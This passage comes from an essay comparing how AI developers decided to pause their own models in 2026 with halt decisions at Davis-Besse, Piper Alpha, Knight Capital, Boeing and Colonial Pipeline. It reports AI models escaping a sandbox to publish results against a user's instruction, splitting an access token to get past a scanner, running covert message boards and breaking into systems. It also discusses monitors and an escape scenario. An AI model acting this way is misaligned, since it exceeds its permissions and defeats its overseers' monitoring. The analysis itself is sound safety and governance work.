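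Anthropic has since clarified, in its April update, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, according to the version log on its website (Anthropic, 2026). By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went a little further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't list. In October, Anthropic published a roadmap that treats the speed of research as a separate question from safeguards for particular models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

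On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That counts against the company's harshest critics, but a pause in general release does not necessarily stop a company from using a model itself.

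### OpenAI's rules for Critical models

OpenAI has a firmer written rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. A Critical model in hacking could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A Critical model in self-improvement could fully automate AI research. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and for hacking also before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

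Unlike Anthropic's commitments, this halt does not depend on who is ahead. It also covers internal use, because OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development whether or not it plans to release them. But under the table of thresholds, the halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. The framework separately requires that the safeguards for a Critical model sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

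OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, even against the group's advice, and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". Only the board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision.

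| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay or halt | A highly capable model, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably careful | A model that reaches Critical |
| Allowance for rivals | Part of the trigger | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The chief executive or a designee |
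| The board's part | It must approve, with a separate trust, if the case for going ahead rests heavily on rivals' risks | It may reverse a decision |

Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a rival has released such a model, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, although here too the company itself judges whether it has met them.

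At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, which is more authority than OpenAI gives its advisers. But at both companies, the people who decide whether to stop are also responsible for the company's success. An advisory group can supply a better estimate of p, but it has no power over how the chief executive weighs C.

OpenAI's thresholds, like Anthropic's, mostly measure what a model can do. The framework's fast track lets the group urgently review a rapidly developing risk and has its chair coordinate with leadership on an immediate response. The framework has no rule that a model caught attacking another company must stop.

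### After the company catches a model

In August 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* that it might not. He imagines a company whose AI systems can do almost all intellectual work and mostly do AI research inside the company. A weaker model that the company trusts checks their actions and passes the most suspicious ones to people. One day it passes on an action that looks very much like preparation for an escape.

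In Shlegeris's story, alarmed researchers at first shut everything down and study what happened, but they learn little and cannot show that retraining has removed the cause. A few days later, a colleague who wants to move fast asks the boss to turn the model back on. The colleague argues that the model was in a strange situation, that this was one action among an immense number, and that competitors will not wait. Shlegeris finds this case strong enough that a company might well resume using a model it had caught, though he does not claim that every boss would give in.

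The colleague's arguments each change terms in the stopping threshold. Calling the episode a strange exception lowers p, and pointing to competitors raises C and lowers the loss a pause would avoid. C is also as high as it could be in this story, because the AI does nearly all of the company's work.

Events in 2026 support part of this. When OpenAI let the June run continue, and when Anthropic first explained to Congress its models' three break-ins, people had a reasonable explanation that made the behavior look like a product of the test, much as the colleague in the story does.

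OpenAI shut down the whole model family after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it gave up the model it was training. Both decisions are evidence against Shlegeris's view. The second was probably a bigger sacrifice, since a model in training represents a larger investment than a test. Public embarrassment may explain the first decision, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, but it explains the second less well, because OpenAI's own alert had caught the agent.

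However, none of these models was doing almost all of its company's research, so OpenAI could replace them. The July agents also weren't trying to escape, so their developer had less reason for alarm than the company in the story. Shlegeris's prediction looks too gloomy for 2026 and remains untested for the kind of company he described. But he did pick the right moment to watch. Companies usually stop something when they are frightened, and the harder decision comes a few days later, when nobody has found the cause and everyone wants to get back to work.

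### Pressures that no incentive explains

The discussion so far has treated the developer as deciding by calculation, but with the wrong figures. Organizations also depart from the calculation in ways that correcting the figures would not fix.

One reason is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it. The organizational psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to act as executives of an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, learned that it had then done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million. The others made only the second decision, after learning that a predecessor had made the first.

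Students who had personally backed a division that then did badly gave it the most, about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave roughly $8 million to $9 million. Money already spent should not affect the decision, since C includes only the future cost of a stop. The students were risking imaginary money, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an AI company, but the tendency is familiar. A research leader who has argued for a training run for months will find a warning about it harder to believe than a colleague who opposed the run will. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI in June or July. The obvious precaution is to let someone other than the person who launched a run decide whether to end it.

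The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged the rings, which the design was not supposed to allow. After each flight they analyzed the damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable, and flew again. They came to expect damage that had once been a warning, a change Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

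Vaughan's most surprising finding was that the managers had mostly followed the rules. She concluded that they sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, because a series of individually defensible decisions had gradually changed what they considered acceptable. The popular explanation was that they had knowingly traded safety for the schedule, which would be a case of C outweighing p × L. If Vaughan is right, larger fines or stricter liability would have done little, since nobody thought they were taking an unacceptable risk.

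The same drift can easily happen at AI developers. Hacking tests routinely set off hacking alerts, and OpenAI's message board had been in use for weeks without any obvious disaster when the on-call staff found it.

Relaxing after many harmless warnings is partly reasonable, because each one is evidence that p is low, but people tend to overestimate how strong that evidence is. If every alert had a 1 percent chance of leading to serious harm, thirty in a row would still pass harmlessly about 74 percent of the time. A team could easily see thirty harmless alerts, conclude that such alerts mean nothing, and stop pausing for them, even though 1 percent is five times the illustrative threshold for halting a test for a day.

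## How other industries have handled costly halts

AI developers have only a few months' experience deciding whether to stop their own models. Power plant operators, airlines and stockbrokers have faced similar decisions for much longer, and official inquiries into their failures have had much more access than outsiders have had at AI companies. The table compares five cases on the same questions.

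| Case | The switch | Who had a warning | Who could stop | What stopping would cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2001–02 | Shutting down the reactor for an inspection | The owner and the regulator | Either of them | An extra outage in winter | 47 days past the regulator's deadline |
| Piper Alpha oil platform, 1988 | Stopping oil production on neighboring platforms | The neighbors' managers | The same managers, though their authority was in question | Lost production | About an hour on one platform |
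| Knight Capital, 2012 | Cutting a trading program off from the market | Staff who got automatic e-mails, then senior staff | Knight | Part of a day's business | 45 minutes of trading |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Grounding the fleet | Boeing and the US aviation regulator | The regulator | Idle planes and halted deliveries | 135 days after the first crash |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Shutting down the pipeline | A control-room employee | A supervisor | Days without fuel deliveries | A little over an hour |

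### Davis-Besse: the order that nobody issued

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. Its fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot, pressurized water. In 2001 the lid of that vessel, called the head, was six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Tubes passed through the head to carry the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contained boric acid, which can corrode carbon steel if it leaks out.

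Early that year, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed cracks that ran around such tubes instead of along them. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could shoot the tube out of the head and let cooling water escape through the hole. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, responded on 3 August by asking the owners of all 69 reactors of this type about their inspection plans. It considered 12 reactors at high risk and wanted their owners to inspect them by 31 December, which meant shutting them down.

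The NRC's Inspector General (2002), the agency's internal watchdog, described what followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. By 1 November, the owners of ten of the twelve reactors had carried out the inspection or agreed to shut down in time. An eleventh reactor got 19 extra days because it had already been shut for part of the year. Only FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, held out. It wanted to wait for its next refueling outage on 30 March 2002, because an extra outage a few months earlier would cost it revenue. It also told the NRC that a shutdown might strain northwestern Ohio's winter electricity supply, that crews and equipment were scarce, and that inspectors would receive more radiation.

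The evidence against waiting was strong but indirect. Inspections had found cracks at all six of the other running reactors built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine tubes were leaking at Davis-Besse. The plant's license allowed no such leaks and required a shutdown within 30 hours of finding one.

On 16 November, the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut the plant down by the deadline. In his covering note he called it "unacceptable" to run the reactor any longer without an inspection. The agency's lawyers raised no objection, and on 21 November the draft went to the five commissioners. About six days later, the office head had a senior manager telephone FirstEnergy's president to tell him about the order and ask whether the company could offer anything that would persuade the NRC not to issue it.

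FirstEnergy sent a list of commitments the same afternoon. It would shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then, keep its safety systems available and put a dedicated operator in the control room. Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or go ahead with the order, and three people chose the order. The manager running the meeting then called a second vote on a narrower question, whether anyone expected a tube to shoot out, or another serious safety event, before 16 February. Nobody did, and the next day the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer.

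The draft order rested on a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, so FirstEnergy had to provide that assurance. In the second vote, the staff had to say whether they expected an accident. That question was much easier to answer in the company's favor, because a person could honestly say no while still thinking the risk was too high.

FirstEnergy had not been preparing to fight. Its president told the Inspector General that, shortly before the draft went to the commissioners, he had offered to stop the plant voluntarily before the end of the year if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced, and that he needed only a telephone call to do so. The head of the reactor office confirmed that the company had made this offer.

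### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found cracks in five of its 69 tubes, no worse than the NRC's staff had predicted. During repairs in the first week of March, workers discovered a cavity in the head next to one of the tubes, about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. The acid had eaten through all of the carbon steel, and only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the water. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit agency, the lining had bulged slightly and showed evidence of cracking. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

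Two years later the NRC estimated, with many caveats, that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown. If so, even a shutdown on FirstEnergy's original date of 30 March would have come before a rupture, though by only about two weeks at the short end of the range. The delay didn't cause the cavity, which had been growing for years. Had the plant shut down in December, inspectors would have found much the same hole, and it would have needed similar repairs.

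The more serious failure came earlier. GAO reports that the plant's staff and the NRC's on-site inspectors had seen signs of a leak since the late 1990s. Staff rarely had to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Particles clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an inspector a report with photographs of rust-colored deposits on the head, but the inspector did not remember it. Measured leakage rose to several times its old level but stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. Later analysis estimated that the leak that made the hole was about a fortieth of that limit.

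The cleaning became routine maintenance, an example of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. The NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions.

### Did cost decide it?

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had delayed "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The NRC had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulates, and the head of its reactor office said that weighing a company's costs was proper as long as safety came first. The staff had picked 31 December because it was practical for the owners, not for technical reasons. This weakened the order, because nobody had a good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on that day but unsafe in the first week of January.

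The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding on behalf of the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He wrote that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the short extension posed no significant safety concern, that the original request had allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the February inspection had proved the staff right about the cracks. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for a cavity that nobody knew about.

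GAO found no records that would settle the matter. The NRC had taken no minutes of the decisive meeting and didn't write down its reasons until a year later. The available evidence shows that cost shaped the deadline, the negotiation and the final date, but not that anyone at the NRC believed the plant was unsafe and let it run to save FirstEnergy money. Meserve's appeal to unanimity is still weak, because it relies on the second vote and leaves out the first.

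GAO also examined the risk estimate behind the decision. The NRC put the chance that a tube would break loose at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a break would damage the core at about 1 in 370, for an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under NRC guidelines, staff would generally refuse a change that added 1 in 100,000 a year or more. NRC officials answered that the extra risk would last only seven weeks, which reduced it to about 1 in 200,000, and that they had accepted more at other plants. GAO pointed out that the guideline for temporary relaxations was stricter, at 1 in 2 million. Its consultants added that the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion, which turned out to be a real danger.

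Many NRC staff also believed they needed proof of an actual leak before they could order a shutdown, although the legal test was only whether they had reasonable assurance of safety. GAO called this a Catch-22, since inspectors could get the proof only by shutting the plant down. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions. The agency replied that its existing guidance was enough and complained that GAO's draft was not balanced (NRC, 2004).

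FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the shutdown and restart, which took two years. The NRC fined it more than $5 million, the agency's largest fine ever, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement. FirstEnergy had put off modifying the structure above the reactor head for more than a decade, mostly to save money. The modification would have let its staff see the head's condition.

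### Piper Alpha: the neighbors kept pumping

At Davis-Besse, one owner and one regulator negotiated over one reactor. During the Piper Alpha fire on the night of 6 July 1988, the people who could have cut off some of the fuel worked on other platforms, one of which belonged to another company.

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. An explosion at about 22:00 started a fire that killed 167 people and destroyed the platform, according to FABIG's *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*. Piper sent its oil ashore through a pipeline it shared with two neighboring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Claymore also belonged to Piper's operator, Occidental, and Texaco ran Tartan. As long as these platforms kept producing, they maintained the pressure in the shared line, and oil could flow back through Piper's broken pipes into the fire.

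Each platform controlled its own production, as BTW Media explains, and Piper's manager could not shut down the others. The explosion had also cut the communication links between them. According to popular accounts, Claymore's manager thought he needed permission from the company's onshore office to stop production. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the managers of Claymore and Tartan ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. Their instructions covered a fire on their own platform and seem to have left them unsure how to respond to one on another. Oil continued to flow into the shared line for about an hour, according to the blog moonmetrix.

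An earlier stop would probably have weakened the oil fire, but it could not have saved the platform from the gas. According to IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*, a gas line from Tartan burst at about 22:20, and two more burst at about 22:50 and 23:20. The first released about three tonnes of gas a second. The neighboring platforms could not have emptied these lines in time, however quickly their managers acted.

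Piper had emergency valves to shut off the gas lines, but they were on the platform, and the lines burst on the far side of them. Valves on the seabed would have kept most of the gas away from the fire. According to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen said in 2018 that the management had rejected seabed valves as impractical, despite reports warning of such a fire. People in the accommodation block waited for instructions that might have saved many of them, a minister told Parliament when the inquiry's report came out (Hansard, 1990).

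### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

The managers Cullen described had to decide about somebody else's emergency, but a company can also be slow to halt its own. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks, took 45 minutes to stop a fault in its own software that was costing it money, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator.

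In late July 2012, Knight put new code on the eight servers of its order router, a program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered the routine, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more. By the time Knight stopped it, the router had traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

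An internal system had started e-mailing warnings to a group of staff at 8:01, about an hour and a half before the market opened. The 97 messages named the router and an error in the old routine. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and nobody could quickly work out where the position was coming from.

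Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, or for guiding staff in a serious incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old routine there too.

Most explanations for a developer's reluctance to stop do not apply to Knight. The firm bore most of the loss itself, a pause would have cost it little by comparison, and there is no sign that anyone there argued for carrying on. Staff tried to find the cause first and treated stopping as a later step. Another trading group at Knight already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build an automatic stop but had not put one on the router. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first case under a rule requiring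 brokers to control such risks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: flying while the fix was on its way

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after many other countries had done so.

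The estimate covered decades of flying by thousands of planes, most of which Boeing had not yet built. It implied only a small chance of another crash among the few hundred planes in service during the few months that the fix was supposed to take. Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the FAA accepted a danger that it would not have tolerated permanently, because it expected the danger to end soon. The NRC's estimate held for the cracks it had studied, but the FAA's was probably far too low, since a second crash came within five months.

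### Colonial Pipeline: stopping first

The clearest example of a quick halt is Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the northeastern United States. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the shutdown to a Senate committee in June 2021. Shortly before five in the morning on 7 May, a control-room employee found a ransom note on a company computer and told a supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began shutting the line down at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had stopped all 5,500 miles of it. The company had never before shut down the whole system in its 57 years of operation.

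The supervisor had the authority to order the shutdown without first showing that the attackers could reach the pipeline's controls. Investigators later found no sign that they had, so the shutdown may have been a response to a false alarm. Blount still defended the decision before Congress. That support may matter as much as the authority itself, because a supervisor who expects a public reprimand for a false alarm will probably hesitate the next time.

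Colonial's shutdown was expensive, and other people bore much of the expense. Filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel before the line restarted on 12 May, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. When others bear so much of the expense, a company may be too willing to stop from society's point of view, whereas the usual worry is that it will be too reluctant. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, arguing that Colonial had made the disruption worse by planning poorly for a manual shutdown and restart. A company that has rehearsed its restart has less reason to avoid stopping.

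Colonial also had an unusually clear warning, because the attackers left a ransom note and their target was the company's own business. The supervisor's decision to shut down the pipeline would have been harder if the only sign of trouble had been a steadily clogging filter.

### Do stronger profit incentives make plants less safe?

These cases suggest that the cost of a halt influences the people who decide whether to halt, but there are too few cases to show how much. The economist Catherine Hausman studied this question across the whole US nuclear industry in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

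Most American reactors once belonged to utilities whose prices the states regulated. When a reactor was idle, the utility could usually pass much of the cost on to customers. From the late 1990s, as some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold or transferred about half of the reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. These companies had to cover the cost of idle days themselves. The Inspector General noted this change as part of the background to Davis-Besse.

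Hausman compared how safety changed at these reactors after the transfer with how it changed over the same years at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. This design, known as difference-in-differences, controls for fixed differences between the two groups and for industry-wide trends, such as better training. It assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the transfer. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious violations and workers' radiation exposure.

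She found that, on the available measures, safety did not deteriorate after the transfers, and on some it improved. This happened even though the new owners had more to lose from stopping their reactors and stopped them less. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), found that deregulation and consolidation had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10 percent, mainly by making outages rarer and shorter.

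The likely explanation is that many safety problems also cost the owner money. A fire or a faulty pump forces an unplanned shutdown, so a company that loses revenue when output stops has good reason to maintain its pumps. An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent agents from deleting its jobs or bringing down its package store. Hausman's result is good evidence against the assumption that safety always gets worse when more profit is at stake.

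Hausman's study provides much less evidence about rare disasters, because its data could not have shown a change in their risk. GAO puts the baseline chance of core damage at Davis-Besse at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. Fifty reactors with that risk would have about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one such accident over ten years. If the transfers had tripled the risk, the chance would still be only about 7 percent, so a researcher would most likely see no accidents either way. Hausman's measures capture the frequent, moderately costly failures that an owner already wants to avoid, but miss disasters too large for the owner to pay for.

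### Nobody counts the quiet halts

Hausman's study covers plants whether or not anything went wrong at them. The other cases are a poor guide to how often companies refuse to stop, because they became famous for something going wrong or for a halt that caused a national fuel shortage.

Suppose companies receive 1,000 serious warnings, halt promptly after 950 and carry on after 50, and two of those 50 cases end in disaster. Inquiries will describe only those two cases, in which the company ignored a warning. Someone who read the inquiries might conclude that companies always carry on, although here they halted 95 percent of the time. That reader would also miss the 48 cases in which a company carried on without disaster, so carrying on would look more dangerous than it was.

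The Davis-Besse case is useful because the NRC sent the same warning to a group of reactor owners at once. Ten of the twelve high-risk reactors met the deadline, one got a short extension, and Davis-Besse held out for 47 days. This is a fairly good record, but it makes the industry look slightly better than it was, because some owners already had an outage planned for that autumn and all of them knew the regulator could order a shutdown. Twelve reactors in one country are also too few to establish a general rate of compliance.

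GAO notes that France required more frequent inspections once cracks appeared, and that Japan replaced the vessel heads it thought most vulnerable before finding any cracks in them. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in 28 years, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep on duty. That count alone doesn't show whether owners usually shut down without an order or the NRC seldom uses its power.

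Hindsight also distorts the cases, as Meserve complained. Once a reader knows about the hole in the reactor head, every clogged filter looks like a missed chance to find it, but staff at the time saw the filter reports among thousands of others about the plant. The fairest test is whether people decided reasonably given the information they had. By that standard, the NRC's prediction about the cracks was sound, but its demand for proof and its failure to record its reasons were mistakes it could have recognized at the time. The cases are therefore most useful for learning how a halt can fail, and they are weak evidence of how often halts fail.

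### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Some of these failures have close counterparts at AI companies. FirstEnergy would have paid for an extra outage, while the people living around Lake Erie would have shared the consequences of a meltdown. An AI developer would likewise pay for a halt, while others would share any harm from not halting, so its threshold for stopping differs from society's.

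Like the NRC, an AI developer may have to act on ambiguous warnings. The NRC's staff wanted proof that only a shutdown could provide, and a developer may be unable to find out why a model misbehaved until it stops using the model and studies it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule improves on the NRC's practice by making unresolved doubt enough to trigger a pause. The rule could still fail as the NRC's deadline did if managers routinely negotiated short exceptions that each seemed safe.

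Authority was unclear on the North Sea platforms, as it was at OpenAI in June 2026. Colonial's solution was to give one named role the power to stop everything, which would be easy to copy. Knight is the closest match because it involved fast software, unread warnings, and staff who tried to diagnose a fault while it was still doing damage.

In other respects, AI is the harder case. Unlike a corroding reactor, an AI system may hide its misbehavior, behave better while it is being watched, or copy itself elsewhere. FirstEnergy could remove the danger by replacing one piece of steel, whereas a developer may have to find checkpoints, credentials and altered software. Engineers also had decades of data on how cracks grow, which is why the NRC's staff predicted them so well. Nobody has comparable data on how misbehavior develops in a new model, so a developer's estimate that a short delay is safe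 deserves less trust than the NRC's did.

People outside the organization could also see some of what was happening in the older cases, but they have no such view of a developer's internal network. The NRC had inspectors working at Davis-Besse, neighboring platforms could see the fire on Piper Alpha, and Knight's trades moved prices on a public market.

AI is easier to halt than a nuclear reactor in one important respect, because pausing a software run costs little. Shutting down Davis-Besse meant finding specialist crews, scarce inspection equipment and replacement fuel, and forgoing weeks of revenue. A developer can stop a test, look at the logs and restart it the same afternoon. FirstEnergy's excuses would be absurd from a team that wanted to keep a hacking test running, but less so from a company halfway through training its next main model.

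## What AI developers halted in 2026, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on their own models several times in 2026. The table lists the halts they have described publicly, in rough order of date. In the table, "pretraining" refers to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model through trial and reward.

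| What stopped | Trigger | Who noticed | What kept running | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to its long-running model | The model got around restrictions | OpenAI | Work with other models | No dates given; over several weeks before 20 July | Not given |
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Runs without such tools | Resumed piece by piece over several weeks | "Great cost and delays", no amount |
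| Anthropic: external hacking tests from 23 July, and high-risk training environments | Unauthorized actions by Claude | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Other training | Several weeks for the training environments | 150 engineers moved |
| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard, 7 August | Astra's results in hacking tests | OpenAI | Astra work that met the standard | Many jobs still paused on 18 August | Slower research |
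| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in and Astra's results | OpenAI | Other research | Two weeks, before 18 August | Delay, no amount |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | OpenAI | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Delay, no amount |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | An automatic alert | Work without tools, and weaker models | 11 days from 20 September | The model in training |
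| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Unauthorized behavior | OpenAI's researchers | Possibly internal use | Indefinite | A planned October release |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, and full internal deployment of one | Safety work falling behind | Anthropic | Models already on sale | Indefinite, announced 30 November | "Costly delays", no amount |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | Other research | At least six weeks | Over 100 more staff moved |

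Nearly everything in the table comes from the companies' own statements, some published weeks after the event. Neither company reports that a court or regulator ordered any of these halts.

### The long-running model

The best example of a developer noticing a problem and stopping came before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company allowed only limited, monitored internal use of the model.

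Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. After a user told it to post its results only to Slack, it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to block outside access, and published them on GitHub. The public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to submit through GitHub, which conflicted with the user's instruction, but neither instruction allowed it to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model.

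In a second case, the model found that private submissions from other systems had already solved its problem, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces that its program joined while running, so that the whole token never appeared in one place. It described this as a way around the scanner in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

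OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behavior. They suited models that work for shorter periods, and each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access while it rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and trained the model to keep its instructions in mind during long tasks after finding that its models got worse at this as a task went on. A new monitor follows the whole session rather than judging one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user.

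Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then allowed limited use again, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is what premises 4 and 5 of the off-switch argument require, and nobody outside the company had to raise the alarm. There is less evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't say how much the monitor caught, and a replayed task doesn't always produce the same misbehavior. One of the misses that OpenAI called minor was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. The monitor also lets the user decide whether a paused session may continue, and the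 user is often the person who most wants the result. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule gives that decision to its response teams.

The stop was also easy. Few people had access to the model, and OpenAI mentions no release that depended on it, so C in the stopping threshold was small. The misbehavior had already happened, so nobody had to guess whether the warning was real, and p was close to 1.

During the same months, OpenAI failed to act on the agents that were using its package store as a message board. Its August post on pacing model development helps explain the difference. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Staff use of the long-running model was part of that focus, but the ExploitGym tests were not. A company can therefore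 be good at detecting problems in the work it worries about while missing nearly all of them elsewhere.

### OpenAI's August pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

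On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and a test result triggered the pause before the model had harmed anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risk. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

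OpenAI's rule for Critical models led to only a partial halt, because Astra work that met the new controls continued. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Moving that work first partly answers the objection that stopping a model also stops the research meant to make it safe.

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence of how its models behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra to selected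 customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first limits on the model. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

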